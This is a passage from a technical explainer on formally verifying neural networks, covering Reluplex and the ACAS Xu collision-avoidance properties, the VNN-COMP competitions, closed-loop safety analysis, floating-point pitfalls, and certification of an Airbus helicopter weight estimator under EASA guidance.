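- the direction of the intruder, θ, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, ψ, also measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the aircraft's own speed, v_own
- the intruder's speed, v_int
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The researchers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time. Each network takes the other five inputs and gives every advisory a score, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 units between the inputs and the scores. Each unit adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0.

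Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but they can't check a network that way because it gives an advisory for every possible combination of distance, angles and speeds, which are too many to list.

### Testing points and proving regions

Engineers had tested the collision avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such a test covers only the points it samples. Even a grid with 100 values for each of a network's five inputs, which would have 10 billion points, could miss a wrong advisory between two of them.

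Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have across whole regions. In words, property 3 is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". As a formula, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it covers every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

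and requires that

s(clear) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}

where s is the score. Some turn must therefore always score better than flying on.

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether such a property holds. It searches for a counterexample, which here is an input in the region for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. A single counterexample disproves the property. If the verifier proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including those that tests would miss.

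### Bounds and case splits in a small network

Consider a network with inputs x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest way to check this is interval bound propagation, which passes the smallest and largest possible values through the network one step at a time:

1. x1 − x2 is between −1 and 1, and so is x2 − x1.
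2. After the ReLU, each term is between 0 and 1.
3. The sum is therefore between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the method treats the two terms as independent, although they can't both be 1. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter bound. If x1 ≥ x2, the second term is 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 < x2, the first term is 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The maximum is therefore 1, reached for example at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the requirement holds.

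A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting both ranges at 0.5 gives four smaller squares, and interval bounds on each give a maximum of 1.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every property that is true. Interval bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, since it could not prove the limit of 1.5. Adding enough case splits makes it complete, but each ReLU can be on or off, so two ReLUs can require four cases, and the 300 in an ACAS Xu network can require 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

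### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex avoids most of these cases by splitting only when it has to. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, to networks with ReLUs. The search runs as follows:

1. Write the network's weighted sums as equations and the input region as limits on the inputs.
2. Add the opposite of the property. For property 3, this is that the score of "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four.
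3. Start with a value for every quantity, even if some values break the limits or don't fit the ReLUs.
4. Repair the values that are outside their limits, then the ReLUs whose output isn't max(0, input). One repair may spoil another value, so repeat.
5. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split into a case where its input is positive or zero and a case where it is negative or zero, and search each separately.

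If all the values eventually fit, they include an input that violates the property. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property is proved.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the repairs with a network that has one input x and the output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They look for an x between 0 and 1 for which the output is between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0, so the output is too low, and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The two terms no longer add up to the output, so Reluplex raises the first term to 0.5. That term no longer equals the ReLU of its input, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, which forces x to be 0.5. All the constraints now hold, and the search ends without a split.

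Reluplex also keeps tightening the bounds on each variable, which often settles a ReLU without a split. In the two-input example, once x1 ≥ x2, the input of the second ReLU can't be positive, so only two cases need checking instead of four. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

Earlier specialised tools had only handled networks with, for example, one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues got these results in 2017:

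| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
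| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, flying away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
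| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Far-away intruder after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

Reluplex proved that the property held in 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, found counterexamples in 36 and gave no answer in 5. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations. The researchers planned to correct it by retraining the network, and would then have to prove its other properties again.

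### What current tools can handle

Researchers now compare verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets. The problems still include the ACAS Xu properties. Tools now have 116 seconds to check each property on each network, whereas Reluplex needed 50 hours to prove property 6.

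The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines case splits with better bounds. Instead of a lowest and a highest number for each unit, it calculates straight-line limits that depend on the inputs. This makes a large difference in the two-input example. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most

(x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the exact maximum appears without any split. Graphics processors can calculate such bounds for many cases at once.

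The problems in the 2026 competition vary widely in size and type:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advisory obeys a rule across ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays stable, or moves in the expected direction, when sensor readings shift |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
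| Image classifiers for 100 or 200 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

A network can be included in the competition without any tool proving anything about it. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems by a proof or a counterexample, leaving 209 unsettled. The classifiers with millions of parameters account for 400 problems, each with a limit of 100 seconds. Even if these include all 209 unsettled problems, the tool settled at least 191 of the 400. The totals give no such minimum for VGG-16, because all 18 of its problems could be among the 209.

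Most of the image properties are also much weaker than the ACAS Xu properties. With five physical inputs, developers can describe a whole type of encounter by setting limits on distances and speeds. Nobody can describe "all pictures of a stop sign" by setting limits on pixels, so researchers take one test image and prove that small changes to it don't alter the label. This is called local robustness, and the proof doesn't cover a new photograph.

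Training a network for even local robustness can reduce its accuracy. The 2026 competition included networks that developers had trained to make such proofs possible. One of them correctly labelled 83.5 per cent of the test images in a ten-class collection. For 66.0 per cent of the test images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value would alter the correct label. When the developers trained the same type of network to withstand changes of 8/255, ordinary accuracy fell to 57.2 per cent and the proved share to 35.5 per cent.

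Verifiers also exist for decision trees and tree ensembles. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the distance is below 2,000 feet, until it reaches an answer. Each answer applies to a box-shaped region of inputs, and a verifier can check the boxes one by one. A tree ensemble adds up or averages the answers of many trees, so the verifier has to consider which boxes overlap. *Decision trees* (Blockeel, Devos and colleagues, 2023) discusses ways of checking finished tree models against formal constraints and of imposing the constraints during training. It also notes that tree ensembles are often the most accurate models for data in tables, so a developer who wants a proof doesn't always have to use a neural network.

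### The right property and the right inputs

A proof is a strong form of verification, but validation still has to establish that the property as written is the one that matters. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 show how hard properties are to write, because the error was in the property rather than the networks. The researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory.

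Property 3 is a sensible check, because a violation would have revealed a serious fault, but the proof doesn't show that the aircraft avoid each other. The two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass within a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. The usual definition of a near mid-air collision is a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet at the same altitude, so if the aircraft are already at the same altitude, even the correct advisory comes too late to prevent one.

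The proof also doesn't account for sensor error. If the intruder is 1,700 feet away but the sensor reports 1,900, the network's input is outside the region for property 3, and the proof doesn't apply. If developers know the error is at most 200 feet, they can try to prove the property for every reported distance from 1,300 to 2,000 feet.

### The whole encounter

The network gives a new advisory every second, and each turn the aircraft makes changes the inputs for the next advisory. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, researchers have to analyze the network together with the movement of both aircraft, which is called closed-loop verification.

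Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the 45 networks under favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million groups, according to the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, the previous advisory, and whether their altitudes are converging.
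2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Round those positions, headings and speeds to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the situations in which the networks would have advised the turn that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier situation is left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active.

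If step 4 reaches that distance, there is a complete path from a safe start to a collision. Bak and Tran then replayed the path with the original networks and no rounding. They usually found a real collision within a minute.

In one of their cases, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. A remote pilot with both tracks on a screen could have noticed this error. In another case, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

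They also measured how often random testing would have found collisions. In 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, there were 17 collisions on average. When the altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, or about seven in 150 million encounters. A developer who ran 1.5 million encounters with converging altitudes would most likely have seen no collisions.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports safety proofs for two similar open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. Bak and Tran point out that one analysis of the horizontal system assumed fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. With the same two speeds, they also proved a rounded version of the 45 networks safe, in about a minute. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but a proof for one pair of speeds is little help to an operator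 whose aircraft may meet intruders at any speed.

Bak and Tran found a wider range of speeds for which the rounded system avoids all collisions under their assumptions. It does so if the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but not at 950 to 1,000. This gives the end user a permitted speed range that software can monitor throughout a flight. However, 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, which is faster than an airliner cruises, so the range excludes almost every flight of an unmanned aircraft. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Ruling out every collision would require the continuous-time version that Bak and Tran describe as a possible extension.

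### Rounding errors and mistakes in the verifier

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which rounds them to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding the first sum drops the 1. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two computers that run the same network can therefore produce slightly different scores, which can change the advice near the boundary between two advisories.

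The verifier also makes rounding errors. Katz and colleagues regularly measured Reluplex's accumulated error and restored the original equations when that error grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that such errors can be exploited in practice. They took an existing network that a complete verifier had declared robust around certain inputs and found slightly changed inputs that disproved the claim. They also built networks designed to make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. These are deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often rounding would invalidate a proof by accident.

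Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must account for every rounding step, both in the network and in its own calculations. Developers can also make the copy of the network on the flight computer match the original bit for bit, as a later section on a helicopter weight estimator describes, but the proof must still cover that computer's arithmetic. Bak and Tran's method avoids the verifier's rounding problem because it only runs the networks on a finite list of rounded inputs. Rounding the inputs makes the networks behave like a large lookup table again.

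Rounding also makes it hard to decide which verifier is right. Under earlier VNN-COMP rules, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a property within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to lie exactly within the stated region. If its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the organisers don't count the counterexample as evidence against a tool that claims a proof.

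Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug, and α,β-CROWN did so once. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, had no such failures. Its developers built it with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a written proof for each property that a tool claims to have proved. A regulator could then check the proof with a separate program instead of trusting the verifier that produced it.

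## A helicopter weight estimator: from requirements to retraining

The developers of the collision avoidance networks could specify the right answer in advance for some situations. For example, the aircraft should turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. For many models, nobody can write such a rule. A helicopter's weight affects its speed, climb and engine power at take-off, but no simple formula turns sensor readings into a weight. The developer can only require the estimates to be close on average. The developer then has to show that they will be as close on future flights, and on a flight computer that does its arithmetic differently from the training computer.

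*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) follows one model through these steps. The team works at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre. The estimator is not certified, but the team describes its documents as a good starting point for certification.

### A weight that no sensor measures

Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor. The current method adds the operational empty weight (the airframe, engines, equipment, fluids and crew), the fuel and the payload, and is deliberately pessimistic. A more accurate estimate would improve terrain warning systems and let maintenance engineers calculate how much life a part has left, so they could replace it at the right time.

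The model estimates the weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. It receives each parameter twice a second for 25 time steps, so one estimate uses 350 numbers from about 12 seconds of a take-off.

The network is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. At step t it updates the memory c and produces an output h:

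c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t

h_t = o_t · a(c_t)

Here c̃ is the new information. The network calculates three gates, f, i and o, from the current readings and its previous output. The gates control how much of the old memory it keeps, how much new information it adds, and how much of the result it passes on. The function a limits or reshapes the memory before output. This network processes the take-off readings forwards and backwards, and a final layer turns the results into one weight. The memory starts at zero for every estimate, so earlier flights can't influence it.

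Without a weight sensor, the weights treated as correct in training must come from another source. If those weights were all 100 kilograms too high, the model would learn to overestimate by about that much, and a test against weights with the same error would not reveal it. Three of the researchers describe the data and training in a companion paper.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

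Engineers often draw the development of aircraft software as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs up through tests of the finished software against each level of requirements. A learned model doesn't fit this picture well, because much of its behaviour comes from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term learning assurance for the additional evidence that a developer has controlled the data and training.

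EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, proposed a W-shaped process for this in 2020. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe its steps:

1. Set the requirements for the system and the model.
2. Collect, label and divide the data.
3. Choose the metrics, the candidate models and the method for selecting one.
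4. Train the candidates and select the best.
5. Evaluate the selected model on the test set.
6. Implement the model on the computer that will run it in service.
7. Verify the implemented model, including its speed, memory use and accuracy.
8. Check independently that the team used the data correctly throughout.
9. Verify the requirements of the whole system.

The first V ends with a trained model that works on the developers' computers, and the second ends with one that works on the aircraft. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that the model's performance guarantees still hold after this move. Valot and colleagues concentrate on the second V, but they first had to write the model's requirements because those in the companion paper were not detailed enough. They used these new requirements directly as the top-level requirements for the flight software. This connects the training process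 to DO-178C, the existing standard for aircraft software, which has no separate category for learned behaviour.

They assume that the estimator needs Design Assurance Level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. Level C is for software whose failure could significantly reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload. Levels A and B are for failures with more serious consequences.

The rules for this process are still drafts. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply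 the standards to the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*), but had not done so by September.

Until EASA adopts rules, its concept paper on machine learning shows applicants what the agency is likely to expect. EASA says the second issue, from March 2024, is usable but not definitive guidance. The proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June 2026, adds other AI techniques and more autonomous systems.

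Industry is writing its own standard for machine learning in aviation, which EUROCAE, a European standards body, calls ED-324 and SAE International, an American one, calls ARP6983. The standard is still a draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. Valot and colleagues worked from the draft that EUROCAE opened for consultation in 2025, so the final standard may require evidence that they did not produce.

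### Fourteen limits and a validity flag

The estimator's operational design domain consists of a lower and an upper limit for each of the 14 parameters, which apply at every time step. It is a bounding box like the ones chemists use. A sensor might measure altitudes from 0 to 6,000 metres, for example, but the developer can set narrower limits for the model. Valot and colleagues say the developer might do this because the data contain too few examples from part of the sensor's range, or because the model performs badly there even with enough examples.

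With each estimate, the software returns a flag that is true if the inputs are inside the domain and false otherwise. Written rules set the flag, so engineers can test them like any other software. A rule can also combine two parameters, for example by rejecting the estimate when one is below a limit and the other is above a different limit. Such rules can exclude some unusual combinations that separate limits on each parameter would accept, but developers can write them only for combinations that someone already knows are a problem.

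To catch other unfamiliar inputs, the planned system includes a second learned model, an out-of-distribution detector. Valot and colleagues leave it out of their requirements and tests, but plan to develop it together with the estimator later. The detector learns without labelled examples, which the draft of ED-324 does not yet cover. Until it is developed, a validity flag of "true" means only that each reading is within its limits and that no rule excludes the combination. The estimator's training data may still not include a similar take-off.

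### What the model had to achieve

Valot and colleagues report these requirements and results:

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, as a share of the maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| Explained variance | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Upper 99% bound on the mean error | Below 3.15% | Below 2.0% |
| Lower 99% bound on the explained variance | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |
| Numerical stability: change in the estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the smallest possible change in the inputs | Below 0.001 | Met with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 16-bit integers |
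| Robustness: values inside the network stay within their specified ranges | Always | Shown by calculating bounds |
| Copying: the flight computer gives the same output as the trained model | Identical to the last bit | Met in 8 of 9 configurations |

The mean error is the average size of the gap between the estimated and true weights, whether the estimate is too high or too low. The paper gives no weights in kilograms, but for a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 6,000 kilograms, the 3 per cent limit would be 180 kilograms and the measured error of 1.9 per cent would be 114.

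Explained variance, or R², compares the model with a constant guess:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true weight, ŷ is the estimate and ȳ is the average true weight. A model that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect model would score 1. This second metric is needed because a small mean error can be easy to achieve. If every helicopter in the test set weighed between 5,400 and 5,600 kilograms, a constant answer of 5,500 would never be wrong by more than 100 kilograms. It would pass the first requirement without using a single sensor reading, but its R² would be 0.

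The results meet both limits. Validation must also establish whether those limits are right, and Valot and colleagues don't derive the 3 per cent from the accuracy that a terrain warning or a maintenance calculation needs. The metric also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. A heavy helicopter climbs less well than a light one, so a warning system that receives too low a weight may predict that the helicopter will clear a ridge when it can't. Too low a weight can also make a worn part seem to have more life left than it does. The pessimistic method in use today guards against underestimates, but a model could meet every requirement in the table while underestimating half the time. A separate limit on underestimates would address this.

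### How many test samples are enough

The mean error of 1.9 per cent comes from 2,110 test samples, and a different 2,110 would have given a slightly different figure. Valot and colleagues require a probability of at least 99 per cent that the error across the whole operational design domain is within 5 per cent of the measured value. They check this in two ways.

The first is bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result would vary between test sets by drawing new sets from the existing one. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

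1. List the 2,110 errors.
2. Draw 2,110 errors from the list at random, returning each one before drawing the next. Some errors come up several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the mean of the draw.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the means.
5. Discard the lowest 50 and the highest 50. The rest cover the 99 per cent interval.

The upper end of the interval was below 2.0 per cent of the maximum take-off weight. Valot and colleagues compare it with 3.15 per cent, which is their original limit of 3 per cent plus a twentieth. Their written requirement is stricter because it adds the twentieth to the measured value of 1.9 per cent, which gives a limit of about 2.0 per cent. The model meets that requirement narrowly, if at all, and the figures are rounded too coarsely to show whether it passes.

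The second method tests the strict requirement directly. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of n errors has a standard deviation of σ/√n. In 99 per cent of test sets, the measured mean will be within 2.576 of these standard deviations of the true mean. This margin has to be smaller than 5 per cent of the mean absolute error (MAE):

2.576 × σ/√n < 0.05 × MAE

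Solving for n gives the required number of samples:

n > (2.576 × σ / (0.05 × MAE))²

Valot and colleagues measured σ = 0.05 and report that n must be greater than 1,811. Their 2,110 samples are enough.

A reader who puts the published error of 1.9 per cent into this formula gets a very different answer:

(2.576 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.019))² ≈ 18,400

By this calculation the test set would be almost nine times too small. A difference in units probably explains this. The network's output is on a normalised scale, where 0 is the operational empty weight and 1 is the maximum take-off weight, rather than in kilograms or shares of the maximum take-off weight. Working backwards from 1,811 samples gives a mean error of about 0.06, which makes sense on this scale. For the helicopter in the example, the scale covers 1,900 kilograms, so 0.06 is 114 kilograms, or 1.9 per cent of the 6,000-kilogram maximum.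 The two figures agree for any helicopter whose operational empty weight is a little over two-thirds of its maximum.

The standard deviation supports this explanation. When errors are normally distributed around zero, their absolute sizes have a standard deviation of about three-quarters of their mean size. A standard deviation of 0.05 fits a mean of 0.06 reasonably well but would be very large for a mean of 0.019. With a mean of 0.06 and 2,110 samples, the margin is 4.6 per cent of the mean error, just inside the permitted 5 per cent. The upper bound is then 1.99 per cent of the maximum take-off weight, which also matches the bootstrap.

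The same error looks larger on the normalised scale. The helicopter is already known to weigh at least 4,100 kilograms, so the model only has to estimate where its weight falls within the 1,900 kilograms above that. The average error is 6 per cent of that range.

The narrow 99 per cent interval applies to the average error and is of little use for judging the error on a single take-off. With a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the typical error (root mean square) is about 0.078, or 148 kilograms in the example. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one estimate in twenty is wrong by more than 290 kilograms. A crew or a warning system would need a prediction interval to allow for such errors, but the requirements do not include one.

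Both methods also assume that the samples are independent, which take-offs of the same helicopter may not be. One aircraft might have a slightly faulty airspeed sensor that shifts all its estimates in the same direction. Suppose the 2,110 samples came from 100 helicopters, with about 21 from each, and errors on the same helicopter had a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the sample size by

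1 + (21 − 1) × 0.1 = 3

This leaves the equivalent of about 700 independent samples, far fewer than the 1,811 required. Valot and colleagues don't report how many helicopters the test set covers. A developer can avoid the problem by resampling whole helicopters instead of individual take-offs.

A change in operating conditions is harder to deal with. Resampling covers only sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of take-offs for the test set. It can't produce a kind of take-off that the set lacks, and on average it keeps the set's original mix. Suppose the mean error is 1.9 per cent overall, but 5 per cent for the 2 per cent of test samples that come from high mountains. The mean error of the rest is then about 1.84 per cent. If a mountain rescue service makes 60 per cent of its take-offs in high mountains, its mean error would be about 3.7 per cent. This is above every limit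 in the table, even though each take-off could be inside the permitted altitude range and have a valid flag.

Valot and colleagues define generalisation as meeting the requirements on all possible data in the operational design domain, including data from years of future service. Their statistics support a claim of generalisation only if future flights resemble the test flights. The rescue service could calculate its own expected error if it had separate results for each type of operation, and monitoring in service would show whether the mix of operations had changed.

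### From the training computer to the flight computer

The stability requirement limits the effect of rounding differences between the training computer and the flight computer. If every input changes by the smallest step the number format can represent, the output must change by less than 0.001. In the example, that is 1.9 kilograms, which is negligible compared with an average error of 114 kilograms.

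The researchers measured the effect on training data, test data and artificial inputs spread across the permitted ranges, and used bootstrapping to calculate a 99 per cent bound. They found that 32-bit floating-point numbers and 16-bit integers both met the requirement. The integers were more stable than bfloat16, a 16-bit format that uses fewer bits for precision. But the requirement applies to every possible input, and measurements on samples can't establish that it holds for all of them.

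Valot and colleagues used a proof to verify robustness. In the original LSTM, numbers could grow too large for their format because its ReLU functions have no upper limit. They replaced these functions with clamps, which turn anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. They also used clamps in the three gates, replacing a function that requires slow exponential calculations.

The clamps limit how large the memory can grow. In the memory equation, the gates f and i and the new information c̃ are now all between 0 and 1, so at each step the network keeps at most all of the old memory and adds at most 1. The memory starts at 0, so after 25 steps it can't exceed 25. The researchers calculated such ranges for the whole network with interval bound propagation, the method from the previous section. Loose bounds are acceptable here because the values only need to fit the number format.

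The clamps also change what the network computes, and the researchers point out that it may then no longer meet its accuracy limit. In that case, the developer trains it further with the clamps in place.

The final step is to show that the flight computer runs the same model that the team tested. Valot and colleagues require the model's outputs on the flight computer to be bit-for-bit identical to those of the tested model. If they are, the accuracy results also apply to the flight computer, and the team doesn't have to repeat the statistical analysis for each processor.

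They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler, number format and settings, using two processors common in aircraft electronics. Eight gave identical outputs on the test set. The ninth used an instruction called fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once at the end, whereas ordinary arithmetic rounds after each step. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. If the calculator rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088.

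The fused result is closer to the exact answer but different, so the configuration failed. A stricter compiler setting turned the instruction off and made the outputs identical. The failure may not have changed any estimate noticeably. But once outputs differ, the developer has to show that the difference never matters, which takes more work than changing a compiler setting.

The researchers compared the outputs only for the test inputs. The outputs could differ for another input, although this is unlikely if the processor performs the same operations in the same order with the same rounding.

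### Retraining by replacing a data file

A manufacturer may want to retrain the estimator when it has more flight data, or when helicopters begin to fly in new conditions. Changing how conventional aircraft software behaves usually means changing the code, and the developer then has to repeat much of the verification. Valot and colleagues therefore keep the network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) in a file separate from the code, which contains the instructions for running an LSTM. DO-178C already permits a separate file for data that affects how software behaves, and its term for such a file is "parameter data item".

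The code has to work safely with any file it may receive, including one that doesn't exist yet. An interface document therefore fixes the number and arrangement of the weights and limits their norm, a measure of how large the weights in a layer are overall. Limiting the norm also limits the values inside the network. For example, if the absolute values of the weights in a sum add up to at most 3, and every input is between 0 and 1, the sum must be between −3 and 3.

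Valot and colleagues set the limit at the norm of the initial random weights. They observe that weights usually stay close to their initial values during training, and that common training methods tend to shrink them. But a retrained network could still exceed the limit. The developer would then have to train it again under a tighter constraint, or analyse the code again for a wider range.

A checksum, a number calculated from the contents of the file, is used to detect damage to the model's weights. The flight computer recalculates it at startup and compares the result with the original. A match can show that the file is the one the developer released, but not that the weights are any good.

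The code stays the same after retraining, but the model's behaviour does not. Valot and colleagues give no list of the tests to repeat. The following division follows from their requirements:

| Check | Repeat after retraining? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, explained variance and their 99% bounds | Yes | The new weights produce new errors |
| Number of test samples | Yes | The required number depends on the size and spread of the errors |
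| Validity rules | Yes | The new model may perform badly in a different part of the range |
| Numerical stability | Yes | The weights determine how much a small change in the input grows |
| Identical outputs on the flight computer | Yes | The earlier comparison used the old weights |
| Norm and checksum | Yes | Both belong to a particular file |
| Ranges of values inside the network | Only if the first analysis covered just the old weights | An analysis for all weights within the limit still applies |
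| Review of the code | No | The code has not changed |
| Execution time | No | The computer performs the same operations, whatever the weights are |

The paper describes the separate file as containing only the weights, so the validity rules could undermine its advantage. If retraining requires a new altitude limit and that limit is in the code, the developer still has to change the code. Storing the limits as parameter data would avoid this.

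If errors on the old test set guided the choice of new training data, the developer needs fresh flight recordings for the new test. About 1,800 will meet the same margin if the errors are similar. The developer will need more if the model improves mainly on ordinary take-offs and still makes a few large errors, because the mean error then falls while the spread hardly changes. If the mean on the normalised scale fell from 0.06 to 0.04 and the standard deviation stayed at 0.05, the formula would require about 4,150 recordings. The developer could then reasonably accept a wider relative margin, since 5 per cent of a smaller error is fewer kilograms.

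### What reaches the crew

The estimator outputs a weight and a validity flag. Valot and colleagues don't cover the crew's display, the out-of-distribution detector, or the monitoring of the model in service, so they don't establish whether a pilot would see the weight. A terrain warning system could use it internally and give the pilot only a warning. Valot and colleagues also don't specify what the system does when the flag is false, although the pessimistic sum in use today would be an obvious fallback.

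EASA's general expectations apply to this part of the design. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that users need information to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, and that the amount of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they handle alerts, explanations, training and ways to override the system, and whether the role they expect humans to play is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that just putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

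EASA's concept paper treats explanations for developers and investigators as part of AI assurance, and explanations for people operating the system as part of human factors. An engineer may want to know which of the 14 parameters most affected an incorrect estimate, but a pilot with a few seconds to react to a warning has little use for that. Under EASA's general wording, the crew would need to know that the weight is an estimate, that it applies only to the take-off, how large its errors usually are, and what the system uses instead when the estimate is invalid.

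The pilot could also check the estimate against the sum of empty weight, fuel and payload. The sum tends to overstate the weight, so the estimate should normally be lower. If the sum is 5,200 kilograms and the estimate is 5,700, the gap is more than three times the typical error in the example. The pilot would then have good reason to suspect undeclared cargo, a mistake in the sum or a fault in the model.

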